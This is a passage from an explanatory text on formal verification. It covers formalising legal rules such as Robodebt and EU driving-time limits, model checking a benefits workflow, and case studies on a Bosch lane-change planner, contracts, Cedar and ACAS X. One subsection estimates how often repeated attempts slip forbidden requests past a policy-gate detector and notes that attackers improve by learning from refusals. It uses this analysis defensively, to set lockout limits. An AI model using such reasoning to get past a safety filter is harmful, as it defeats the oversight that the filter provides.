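Even 83 per cent is low for a whole specification. If a benefits office had ten requirements and the errors were independent, all ten formulas would be right about 16 per cent of the time. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, however, the errors were concentrated in a few requirements. One was that the person who started a call may talk while the others may only listen. The models often wrote a formula that covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and only 27 per cent of first tries were correct. This weakness matters because rules about who may do what are common in access control and benefits administration.

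Automatic checks on the formula alone don't ensure that it has the intended meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2 per cent of the specialised system's formulas were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but fewer than a third as many had the right meaning. Vaccarino and colleagues found that asking a language model to review its own work broke 11.8 per cent of the specifications that had been correct. They had more success using fixed checks, such as whether the number of objects in the specification matches the number in the text, and keeping a rewrite only if it reduced the number of problems found. This approach broke only 1.3 per cent of the correct specifications and raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over a single attempt. Such checks still can't detect a requirement that was wrong in the original English.

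### A precise statement of the wrong requirement

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear case of this last problem. The scheme looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had declared with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, up to a year. If a person did not supply better evidence, the scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights and raised a debt if the average was higher than the income declared. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that published its *Report* in 2023, found that using averages in this way was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began.

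Suppose a man earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. His average over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The scheme would count 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits.

An engineer could have written the scheme's requirement as `always (debt raised → average income exceeds declared income)`. Software that worked as its designers intended would satisfy this property, and not vacuously, because debts were raised hundreds of thousands of times. The lawful requirement needs "income earned in that fortnight" in place of "average income". A modeller who tried to write it would have found no such variable in the state, because the annual tax total did not show what was earned in each fortnight, and this would have been a good reason to consult a lawyer.

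The Australian cancellations described in the first section happened because nobody coded a legal requirement. With Robodebt, the designers chose a requirement that the law did not allow. In other cases the law leaves the choice open, as Guintchev and colleagues found when they wrote the European driving-time rule in Gallina, the language of the proof checker Rocq. Their formal rule takes a list of a driver's daily driving times for one week and returns "true" if the list is within the limits. Somebody has to decide which drives belong on the list before the rule can be applied.

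The regulation defines a week as running from Monday 00.00 to Sunday 24.00, but it measures daily driving time from the end of one rest period to the beginning of the next. A drive that starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday can therefore count towards either week. Suppose a driver has already used the two ten-hour days she is allowed that week when she sets out on a ten-hour drive on Sunday night. She has broken the law if the drive counts towards the old week, but not if it counts towards the new one, unless she drives two more ten-hour days before the following Sunday. A long drive over the next weekend can leave her compliance undecided for another week. Guintchev and colleagues consider this the most serious problem with the rule, because whether a driver complied in one week can depend on how drives in later weeks are allocated.

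The formal version counts a driver as having obeyed the law whenever the driving record is garbled. It is an if-then statement that begins "if this list is a proper record of a week's driving", and a garbled record makes that condition false, so the function returns "true". A programmer who knew this would add a separate check for garbled records.

Guintchev and colleagues do not recommend either language for such laws. Citizens can read the ordinary text, but programmers, who may work for a private contractor, must settle its ambiguities and do so without giving reasons. The formal text has one exact meaning, but few of the people bound by it could read it. A proof can show that a program matches the formal rule, but not that the rule matches what the legislators intended. Still, a legislature that had to approve the formal version would have to decide for itself which week the Sunday night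 drive belongs to.

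## Running the model checker and reading its answer

Once the office has written down a model and a property, it can use a model checker to do the search. The benefit case is small enough to show what happens during the search. In the first version of the rules, the search ends at state F, where a suspended claimant has appealed and nothing more can happen.

### Searching for a stuck case

Suppose the property is that no case gets stuck, meaning that if a state has no next step, the account must be active and the documents received. This check uses the model without the extra steps for delay, because those steps give every state a next step.

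The model checker keeps a queue of states to examine and a record of where it found each one. It takes the state at the front of the queue, checks it, applies every rule whose condition holds, and puts any new states at the back.

| State examined | Result of the check | New states | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has next steps | B, C | B, C |
| B | Has next steps | D, E | C, D, E |
| C | No next step, but finished | None | D, E |
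| D | Has a next step | F | E, F |
| E | No next step, but finished | None | F |
| F | No next step and not finished | None | Search stops |

The model checker then traces its record backwards. It reached F from D, D from B, and B from A, so the counterexample is A, B, D, F. In these three steps, the office sends a notice, the office suspends the account, and the claimant appeals. An engineer who replays them will see that rule 3 no longer lets the claimant upload anything. After the repair, the search examines nine states. Only C and E have no next step, and both are finished cases, so the property holds.

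This is a breadth-first search, which examines every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, so no counterexample is shorter than the first one it finds. A depth-first search follows one trace as far as it can before trying another, so its counterexamples can be long and include unnecessary steps.

Property (c) from the previous section, that a suspended account can always become active again, needs a backward search. The model checker starts with the states in which the account is active, adds every state that has a step into that set, and repeats until the set stops growing. In the first version, the set starts as A, B, C and E and never grows, so the property fails in D and F. In the repaired version, the set starts as A, B, C, E and I, then gains G and H, then D and F. It now includes all nine states, so the property holds. Counterexamples to this kind of property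 are less helpful. The trace A, B, D shows how a claimant's account reaches D, but no single trace can show that the account can never become active again.

### Failures that never end

Property (b), that the office eventually decides every appeal, is harder to check because only an infinite trace can violate it, and a computer cannot store such a trace step by step. The usual method for LTL turns the problem back into a search of finitely many states, and it applies to the model with the extra steps for delay.

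The model checker first negates the property. The negation of "always (appeal pending → eventually appeal decided)" is "at some point an appeal is pending, and it stays pending for ever". Any trace that satisfies the negation is a counterexample to the property.

Next, it turns the negation into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one state at a time. This one has two positions, "watching" and "stuck". It begins in "watching" and may stay there whatever happens. Whenever an appeal is pending, it may also move to "stuck", where it can remain only while the appeal is still pending. The automaton accepts a trace if it can stay in "stuck" for ever. (Automata for other formulas may leave the important position and come back, as long as they visit it infinitely often. Computer scientists call this type a Büchi automaton.)

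The model checker then runs the model and the automaton together. Each state of the combined system is a pair, such as "D, watching". The first version of the benefit case has six reachable states, and an appeal is pending only in F, so seven pairs are reachable: all six states with "watching", and F with "stuck".

An infinite trace through seven pairs must revisit one of them, and the stretch between the two visits can repeat for ever. So if the property fails, it fails on some path that ends in a loop. The model checker looks for a pair with "stuck" that it can reach from the start and that can lead back to itself. It finds "F, stuck", which gives the counterexample A, B, D, then F for ever.

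In larger systems the loop often has several steps. For example, two departments might keep forwarding an appeal to each other, both acting promptly but neither deciding it. An engineer reading such a counterexample should look mainly at the loop, since the path before it only shows how the case got there.

After the repair, an appeal can be pending in states F, H and I, and each has a loop in which everyone delays for ever. The fairness assumption about the claimant from the previous section removes the loop at F, and the fairness assumption about appeals removes the loops at H and I. There are no other such loops, so the property holds.

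The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely matters for the short templates that most administrative requirements fit. The size of the model is usually a much bigger problem.

### When the cases multiply

One benefit case has 16 combinations of values. Ten cases together have 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Most of these are unreachable, but the repaired version still has 9¹⁰ reachable states, about 3.5 billion. At a million states a second, a computer would need about an hour to examine them all, and about 17 gigabytes of memory to store them at four bits per case. Because of this growth, called state explosion, the same computer would need roughly 385,000 years for twenty cases.

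Cases that never affect one another don't need to be combined in one model, because checking one covers them all. They have to be in the same model if, for example, one caseworker can handle only one file at a time, or a suspension in one case changes what another member of the household receives. Four remedies make larger models manageable, but each has a drawback.

Symbolic model checking works on sets of states instead of single states. The condition "the first account is suspended" describes about 550 billion of the 1.1 trillion combinations and takes almost no memory to store. The model checker can apply a rule to the whole set at once. It often stores sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed charts of yes-or-no questions. The size of a diagram depends on the order of the questions. A bad order can eliminate the memory saving, and some conditions have no good order. For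 example, a diagram for the condition that ten claimants each have the same status in two databases needs 30 questions if it covers each claimant in both databases before moving to the next, but 3,069 if it covers everyone in one database before turning to the other.

Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples of at most k steps, where the user chooses k. The checker writes "some trace of at most k steps breaks the property" as one large formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. This is often the quickest way to find a fault, but a clean result at one bound doesn't rule out counterexamples with more steps. In the benefit case, the checker misses the stuck appeal with a bound of two steps and finds it with a bound of three.

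Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the modeller hopes are irrelevant. Suppose she asks whether the first version of the benefit rules ever reinstates anyone, and keeps only the account variable. The merged model doesn't record documents, so it must allow that they may have arrived, and it therefore contains the trace active, suspended, active. Replaying that trace on the full rules shows it is impossible, because reinstatement needs documents and a suspended claimant has none on file. The model checker then adds the documents variable back. Checking the refined model, which has three reachable states, shows that nobody is ever reinstated. Many tools repeat this cycle of checking, replaying and refining automatically.

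A merged model of this kind allows every trace the full model allows, and sometimes more. The smaller models that Cheng and colleagues made by switching crashes off allow fewer. If a merged model has no bad trace, neither does the full one. But this guarantee doesn't cover properties that require a good trace to exist. For example, the model with only the account variable passes property (c) because it appears to let every suspended claimant recover. Refinement can also continue until the merged model is nearly as large as the full one.

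The last remedy removes equivalent orderings. If the office sends letters in ten separate cases, it can do so in 3,628,800 different orders, which between them pass through 1,024 states. All the orders end in the same state, so the model checker can safely follow just one of them, through 11 states, once it has established that the steps do not affect one another and that the property does not depend on their order. If the office has a rule that the oldest case gets its letter first, the model checker cannot skip the other orders. The remedy is most needed in models where all the cases compete for one caseworker, but it helps least there because few of the steps are independent.

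### Rules that work only most of the time

Some rules depend on a component that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a policy gate uses a detector to recognise forbidden requests, and the detector misses each one independently with a probability of 2 per cent. An ordinary model checker would show only that a miss is possible, which the miss rate already implies. Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step and can check a property such as "the probability that a forbidden request ever gets through is at most 5 per cent".

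Let p(n) be the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through. With no attempts left, p(0) = 0. Otherwise the next attempt either gets through, with probability 0.02, or fails and leaves n − 1 attempts:

p(n) = 0.02 + 0.98 × p(n − 1)

This gives p(n) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Probability that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
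| 100 | 86.7% |

The 5 per cent limit therefore holds only if the gate locks the user out after two attempts. Without a lockout, a persistent user is almost certain to get past even a detector that catches 98 per cent of forbidden requests.

Real models have too many states for a formula like this one. Klauck (2025), in *How to Formally Verify Robotic Systems with Model Checking?*, a lecture for robotics engineers, lists two alternatives. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly recalculates each state's probability from those of its successors until the values barely change. If a person can choose what to do, as an attacker can choose whether to try again, the calculation can use the choice with the highest probability of failure. Statistical model checking instead simulates many random traces and counts the failures. With 10,000 simulated users who each make two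 attempts, the estimate would usually fall within 0.4 percentage points of the true 4.0 per cent. Simulation needs little memory but can easily miss very rare failures.

The answer also depends on the detector's assumed miss rate of 2 per cent. If the true rate is above about 2.5 per cent, even two attempts break the limit. A user with two accounts gets four attempts and a 7.8 per cent chance of at least one miss. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. A detector that misses one wording will probably miss it again, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on the second attempt than on the first. The office would need to measure the detector against people who are trying to beat it before relying on the result.

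### A lane-change planner at Bosch

The most detailed industrial study here is *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* by König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024). They model checked part of the behaviour planner in an automated motorway driving system that Bosch was developing with Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. The planner selects manoeuvres such as lane changes, and the part they checked was more than 1,000 lines of C++ code that determine when the car moves towards the fast lane.

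The planner changed constantly during development, so the team could not write each new model by hand. They built a program that extracts the planner's logic from the code and translates it for nuXmv, a model checker that handles both LTL and CTL. Developers only had to maintain comments matching the code's variables to those of the surrounding model.

That surrounding model, which the team wrote by hand, describes a straight road with three lanes. In each one-second step, every other car may pick a new acceleration, from hard braking at 8 m/s² to speeding up at 6 m/s², and may start or abandon a lane change. The other cars can drive very badly, but the model limits them so that the automated car can always avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking immediately. The property to check was that the automated car never hits a car in front of it.

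The property failed, and the team describes two faults. In one, which they call "lead vehicle occlusion", the planner tracks only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car starts to leave the lane and speeds up, the planner assumes the road is clear and accelerates, but an untracked car further ahead is braking hard. The counterexample has seven snapshots, with the wrong decision in the sixth and the crash in the seventh. König and colleagues point out that tracking two or three cars ahead would not solve the problem, because a longer row of cars could hide the one that is braking.

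The other fault, "double merge", occurs because the planner checks only the lanes next to the car's own. It chooses to move into the middle lane, and the car signals for two seconds while that lane looks empty, then moves over. Meanwhile, a car from the far lane has merged into the same space. König and colleagues accept that the other driver could perhaps have avoided this crash, but they consider the automated car at least partly to blame.

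The team replayed both counterexamples in a simulator with the complete driving software. The crashes happened there too, so both faults were real, at least in simulation. König and colleagues think ordinary testing would also have found them, but with considerably more effort.

How long the checks took depended on the number of other cars and on whether the search was bounded:

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
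|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute at most | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute at most | About 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes at most | 16.6 hours (2 runs) |
| 4 | About 2 minutes at most | 5.7 days (1 run) |
| 5 | About 5 minutes at most | Not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes (2 runs) | Not reported |

The developers would accept about two minutes for a check on each code change, four hours for a nightly check, and five days or more before a release. Bounded search meets these targets easily. The figures for unbounded search understate how long it takes, because they include only runs that finished, and some runs with three or four cars went on for weeks before the team stopped them. Every run in the table was also on a faulty planner and was expected to end with a counterexample, so the times are for finding a fault. The table doesn't show how long it would take to establish that a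 corrected planner has no faults.

The team did get such a result for a much simpler planner of about 100 lines, which they wrote for publication because the real code is confidential. This planner reproduced both faults, and after the team fixed them, nuXmv established that the property holds. They do not claim that this makes a real car safe. Their model assumes perfect sensors and control, and it checks positions only once a second.

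### Contracts between a buyer and a seller

Model checking can also be applied to legal text once someone has formalised it. *SymboleoPC* (Parvizimosaed, Roveri and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks business contracts. A lawyer or engineer first writes the contract in Symboleo, a language that represents a contract mainly as obligations, such as paying on time, and powers, such as the right to cancel. The tool then translates the contract for nuXmv, the same model checker the Bosch team used.

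In their example, a shop sells a computer and must deliver it within seven days. If it is late, the customer may cancel or pay 95 per cent of the price. The formal version looked reasonable but had two faults. A customer who chose the discount after a late delivery owed the full price as well, 195 per cent in all, because any delivery, even a late one, triggered the obligation to pay the full price. Making that obligation depend on punctual delivery fixed this. The other fault, in how the contract added up part-payments, put the shop at a disadvantage. The researchers wrote the contract as an illustration, so the faults show what kind of mistake can occur but not how common such mistakes are in practice.

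To test whether the tool could handle contracts of realistic size, the team counted the clauses in 14 business contracts and generated artificial ones with a similar structure. They ran the tool on an ordinary laptop with a two-hour limit. For contracts with eight powers and no links between the obligations, finding all reachable states took 1.4 seconds with one obligation and 29 seconds with sixteen. Links between clauses made the search faster in 23 of 30 comparisons, because they limit when an event that depends on another clause can happen.

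Parvizimosaed and colleagues conclude that the tool can handle real contracts, though not those with hundreds of clauses. Their evidence for the largest contracts in that range is weak. They write that an artificial contract with 32 obligations and 16 powers exceeded the two-hour limit, and then that the tool can handle contracts of up to that size. The largest of their 14 real contracts, a distribution agreement, is about as large as the one that failed, with 31 obligations and 20 powers. They report no time for this agreement, though its clauses are linked, which may help.

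The choice of algorithm made a large difference to running time. The team generated 1,000 random LTL properties for a contract with 16 obligations and 12 powers, and checked each with two algorithms. One used binary decision diagrams, and the other, IC3, tries to build an inductive invariant instead of finding every reachable state. One property took about five minutes with the diagrams and 14 seconds with IC3, while another took 0.38 seconds with the diagrams and more than an hour and a half with IC3. The whole set took 17 hours with IC3 and well under two hours with the diagrams, but IC3 also handled contracts with 64 obligations and 64 powers. If a check does not finish, it is probably worth trying another algorithm before simplifying the model.

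The tool checks a contract only for the values the user lists, such as two customers, two shops and a range of prices, so a contract that passes could still fail for other values. Lawyers also did not review the Symboleo versions of the contracts, a weakness that Parvizimosaed and colleagues acknowledge. These versions are difficult to write for lawyers with no training in formal languages. In *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*, Zitouni, Anda and colleagues (2024) had language models, mainly GPT-4o, draft Symboleo from English contracts, using 38 combinations of prompt components. They call the results promising but describe the experiment as exploratory. Someone still needs to compare each draft with the contract, for the reasons given in the previous section.

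### What to do with the answer

A model checker reports that a property holds, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

If the property holds, the engineer should next check how much the model left out, starting with the vacuity tests from the previous section. The engineer should also list any constraints added to the model, because each one removes traces, and those traces may have included the ones that broke the property. In the computer sale, for example, one property was that the customer pays only after punctual delivery. According to Parvizimosaed and colleagues, it fails on the plain model and holds once the tool adds a constraint that payment cannot come before delivery has either happened or expired. They derive the constraint from the deadlines, which are seven days for delivery and ten for payment. But the deadlines don't determine the order of events, since a customer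 could pay on the second day for a computer that arrives on the fifth. If customers can pay early, the property holds only because the constraint has removed the traces in which they do.

How much a pass means also depends on the direction of the model's errors. If the other cars in the model drive worse than real ones, the checker can raise false alarms, but a pass is stronger evidence that the planner is safe. König and colleagues chose this kind of model on purpose, because they could test any alarm in the simulator but had no similar test for a pass. Their model also assumes perfect sensors, which makes a pass weaker evidence. A real camera may fail to see a car, so a planner that passes could still crash.

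When the model checker returns a counterexample, the engineer has to find out whether it is a real fault. She should first replay it against the written rules to see whether each step is allowed, and then on a test copy of the actual system. For the stuck appeal, there are several possible outcomes:

| What she finds | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The test system refuses uploads from suspended claimants | The fault is real | Rule 3 |
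| The test system accepts the upload | The model is stricter than the system | The model, and perhaps the written rule |
| The test system refuses, but caseworkers accept documents on paper | The model omits a step outside the software | The model, and probably rule 3 as well |
| The office intended a suspension for missing documents to be final | The property is wrong, or the policy is | The property, once a lawyer has confirmed the policy |

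Testing the parts of the model beforehand helps. Parvizimosaed and colleagues first checked small properties of the building blocks that every contract shares, such as obligations, powers and events. A failure in a particular contract is then less likely to come from a mistake in those building blocks.

Automatic repair makes the distinction easier to miss. *PAT-Agent* (2025) has language models write a model from an English description, run a model checker and revise the model when a property fails. In its example of a car with a key, a door and an engine, the first model let the car drive off with nobody in the driver's seat. The language model may have left out a condition, or the description may have been ambiguous. Revising the model is right if the description clearly required a driver. If it did not, an engineer who built the car from the same description could make the same mistake,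 and the repaired model would pass while the car remained dangerous. So somebody should read the repaired failures as well as the final result.

Engineers usually need to fix a real fault before looking for the next one. König and colleagues found that nuXmv kept returning essentially the same counterexample until they had dealt with its cause. To get two different counterexamples from the same version of the planner, they had to forbid the automated car to change lanes in one of the checks. Such a restriction helps find more faults, as long as somebody removes it before the final check.

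If the model checker runs out of memory or time, the result is inconclusive. A long search without a counterexample is not a partial pass, because the states it never reached may be quite unlike those it did. The running time also does not show how much of the search is left. In the Bosch study, small changes to the code or the model could make a check two or three times slower, and the engineers could not tell "will it finish in a minute or run for another two weeks?" A bounded search that keeps raising its bound never finishes if the property is true.

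An unfinished check can still produce a result worth reporting. If a bounded search has completed 20 steps on a model with three benefit cases, the office can record that no trace of up to 20 steps breaks the property when there are three cases. It should record both numbers, because the search would not have found a fault that needs a fourth case or a twenty-first step.

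## Proving the general case and tying the proof to the deployed code

A proof can cover any number of cases at once, while no computer could search a model of every claimant in a country. Engineers also use proof for quantities that vary continuously, such as an aircraft's height, because most model checkers need such quantities cut into steps, like the one-second steps of the Bosch model. Proof is also worth considering if people will reuse the result, because a proof that leaves speeds and reaction times as symbols still applies when the numbers change, whereas a search has to be rerun.

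### Induction on the benefit case

Property (a) of the benefit case, "suspended → notice sent", is an inductive invariant because it is true at the start and every rule preserves it. We can prove this by checking each rule instead of each state. The table shows this check for the repaired rules, along with an attempt to prove in the same way that no appeal is pending unless the office has sent a notice.

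| Step | "Suspended → notice sent" | "Appeal pending → notice sent" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | True: the account is active | True: no appeal is pending |
| Rule 1 (notice) | Preserved: there is now a notice | Preserved: there is now a notice |
| Rule 2 (suspension) | Preserved: the rule requires a notice | Preserved: only the account changes |
| Rule 3 (upload) | Preserved: only the documents change | Preserved: only the documents change |
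| Rule 4 (reinstatement) | Preserved: the account is now active | Preserved: only the account changes |
| Rule 5 (appeal) | Preserved: only the appeal changes | Fails if the account is suspended without a notice |
| Rule 6 (decision) | Preserved: the account is now active | Preserved: the appeal is no longer pending |

The second statement is true in all nine reachable states, but its proof by induction fails at rule 5. The induction has to cover every state in which the statement is true, including unreachable ones. In one unreachable state, the account is suspended with no notice and no appeal. The statement is true there because no appeal is pending, but it becomes false as soon as the claimant appeals.

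The remedy is to prove the two statements together. Rule 5 requires a suspended account, and the first statement guarantees that such an account has been sent a notice, so the second statement is still true after the appeal. Of the 16 combinations of values, 12 satisfy the second statement and 10 satisfy both. Nine of those 10 are the reachable states. The other (active, missing, notice sent, appeal pending) became reachable when the modeller let documents expire. The proof needs only one more line to cover expiry, because expiry changes only the documents.

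If each claimant has her own four variables, the same table proves both statements for any number of claimants, because every step still changes one claimant's case by one of the six rules. The proof also holds if each caseworker can have only one file open at a time, because that limit only removes steps.

Inductive invariants prove safety properties. Proving a liveness property such as (b), that the office eventually decides every appeal, usually requires a number that keeps falling. In the nine-state model, this number is the most steps an appeal can have left before a decision, not counting delays, which is three in state F, two in H and one in I. Every step except delay reduces the number, and the two fairness assumptions rule out endless delay.

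### Dividing the work between model checker and prover

Engineers usually run a model checker on a small instance before they try to prove anything. If two or three cases are enough to break a statement, the search quickly returns a counterexample, which saves them from trying to prove something false. Once small instances stop producing counterexamples, they use a prover to try to establish the general claim. A failed proof often points to a particular step from a particular kind of state, and the model checker can then check whether the system can reach such a state.

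Suppose the office adds a seventh rule under which it suspends everyone in a household when it suspends one member. The proof of "suspended → notice sent" now fails at rule 7, from a state in which Ann is suspended after a notice and Ben, who lives with her, is active and has had no notice. A search with two cases reaches this state in two steps, so the rule itself is at fault, though a search with one case would have found nothing. The proof's earlier failure at rule 5 started from an unreachable state, and a stronger invariant fixed it.

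*Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) turns this back-and-forth into a method. The protocol lets a group of computers that hold copies of the same data change its membership. To prove it safe, the researchers needed an inductive invariant, and they tested candidates with TLC, a model checker for TLA+. TLC samples states that satisfy the candidate instead of searching from the starting state. It takes one step from each and reports any step that makes the candidate false, which is called a counterexample to induction. If the candidate were "appeal pending → notice sent", the test could return the appeal in rule 5.

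The researchers used these counterexamples to strengthen the candidate. Because the test works only on finite instances and may miss a counterexample, they then wrote a proof in TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. They found no further errors in the invariant while writing it, which suggests that the test had caught the mistakes. The test did little to help them think of an invariant in the first place. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) automates part of that job by generating simple statements that support the main one, as "suspended → notice sent" supports the statement about appeals. The tool found an invariant for an industrial-scale reconfiguration protocol, but the speed of the model checker was a main bottleneck.

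### From a proved model to running code

As with the counter in the first section, a real program may let another event occur between a test and the change that follows it. If a claimant uploads her documents after the program has found them missing but before it writes "suspended", her case goes through A, B, E and G. The model has no step from E to G, so proofs about the model do not cover this program.

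The strongest way to close this gap is to prove that the code refines the model, which means that every trace of the code is also a trace of the model, ignoring details that the model leaves out. Safety properties of the model then also hold for the code. The program above does not refine the model because of the step from E to G. To fix this, the programmer would have to lock the record or check it again before writing.

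The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. Its proofs connect an abstract specification to an executable one and then to the C code (Zhang et al., 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its refinement proofs have about 165,000 lines (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). When the team later added one feature, proving the kernel again took about a person-year. Benefit rules can change every year, so a proof that takes this much work to update would be hard to justify for them.

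Another way is to generate the code from the proved model. This avoids writing the rules twice, but people then have to trust the generator and maintain what it produces. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain why they decided against it for Amazon's access control language. They had written their model in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Lean can produce C code. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and an engineer tracing a failure might have to work backwards through generated C. A bug in the Lean compiler could also create a security hole.

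They chose a third way, writing the code separately and comparing its outputs with the model's on huge numbers of random inputs. This proves nothing about untested inputs, but it lets programmers write ordinary fast code and rerun the same tests after every change.

### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Companies use Cedar to write rules about who may do what. One policy in a sample application lets people do anything with a to-do list they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. *Cedar* (2024) explains that its designers kept the language simple enough to translate completely into logic, so a company that tidies up its policies can check that nobody's permissions have changed.

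Disselkoen and colleagues modelled the engine that decides each request, along with a validator that checks policies for errors before use. They proved seven properties in Lean:

- If any "forbid" policy applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no "permit" policy applies, it denies the request.
- If it allows a request, some "permit" policy applied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
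- Looking only at the policies relevant to a request, which saves time, gives the same decision as looking at all of them.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as a reference to a field that does not exist.
- Every computation ends.

The property about type errors matters because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error and decides on the rest. A "forbid" policy with a misspelt field name could therefore forbid nothing, and a request it was meant to block would go through if another policy permitted it. The first property would still be true, because the broken policy never applied. Users are protected from this only if they run the validator and their data match its description of the application.

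The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs have 5,714, and the production code, written in Rust, has 15,693. Each day, Amazon's servers test the Rust code for six hours per test target. Some tests send the same random policies, data and requests to both the model and the Rust code and compare the answers. Others check the Rust code alone, for example by printing a policy, reading it back in and seeing whether it has changed.

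| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proof about the model | 4 |
| Random comparison of model and code | 10 |
| Random tests of the code alone | 11 |

All four bugs found by proof were in the validator, and one could make it run forever. Random testing missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. The proofs could not have found most of the 21 bugs found by testing, many of which were in parts with no model, such as the code that reads policies. A disagreement between the model and the code doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. In another, the model and the code measured the length of a text differently, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users too.

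Random testing depends on the quality of its inputs. In a typical run, 35.5 per cent of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent. The team also lists nine bugs that testing missed. The most worrying was in the Rust code for "in", the operator that tests whether, for example, an employee belongs to a group. The generators had never produced an input that exposed it. Access rules depend heavily on group membership, and the proof about the model gave no protection against this error in the code.

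### ACAS X: a decision table against proved conditions

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. It gives pilots vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute" or "do not climb". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that an optimisation program, rather than a person, produced the system's rules by filling a table with a penalty for each manoeuvre in each situation. The system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. The optimisation penalises collisions heavily and unnecessary alarms lightly.

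In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) could not prove the table safe directly, so they worked out when a given piece of advice is safe, proved that condition correct, and compared the table with it. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Take advice to climb. Let v be the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the other aircraft, u the advised speed (also relative), and a the smallest acceleration that counts as compliance, which is a quarter of gravity. If the pilot reacts at once, the least she can have climbed after t seconds is

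h(t) = vt + at²/2, until she reaches speed u at time (u − v)/a

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on.

The advice is safe if, at every moment t, the other aircraft is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below h(t). Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. She needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet a second, the advice is safe only if they are at least about 4,950 feet apart.

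The proof has the same structure as the one for the benefit case. If the aircraft start in a safe position, they remain in one as long as the pilot complies and any new advice also meets the condition. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They used two versions of the condition and proved them equivalent. The first, like the version above, refers to every moment t, which makes the safety proof easier. The second is plain arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate quickly for each entry in the table.

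That speed was necessary because the table covers 648,591,384,375 situations. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, the table's advice failed the condition in 15.2 billion situations, or 2.3 per cent, where other available advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7 per cent include situations in which no advice could meet the condition, so not all of them were safe.

The percentage also depends on which situations one counts. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports 14.8 to 15.5 billion failures, depending on how the pilot reacts. This comparison covered only the 196 billion or so situations in which the pilot was not already following advice, so the share of failures among them is nearly 8 per cent.

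One failure shows how advice can create a danger. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. Another is descending at the same rate from 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away. If both carry on, the first will be about 1,000 feet above the second when they pass. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off in the path of the descending aircraft and pass it with a vertical gap of as little as 67 feet. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass, which the designers began correcting. They had also found this kind of behaviour independently, through simulation.

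Most failures were less serious, because the condition assumes that the pilot follows the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. It often delays strong instructions so as not to disturb the pilot unnecessarily. The 2016 paper therefore proved a looser condition that allows for one later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million situations failed it. In one of these, two aircraft are descending close together and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. An immediate instruction to climb would prevent a near collision, but by the time the pilot could respond to a later correction, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent would.

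Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries, and the comparison did not cover the values in between. It also left out adjustments that the system makes near the ground or when the other aircraft also has ACAS X. The proof assumes perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption of straight-line flight and let the other pilot manoeuvre within limits, even in ways that make a collision more likely. Their conclusion is weaker in one respect, because they proved that the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, while the earlier proof covered every way of following the advice.

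These proofs have been reusable, as their makers hoped. Their conditions do not depend on a particular version of the table, so the designers can check each new version against them. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) derived the theorem for one version of the condition from the theorem for an equivalent version, without repeating the hard part of the proof. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested checking each piece of advice against the proved condition in flight and replacing any that fails.

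### Proofs written by AI

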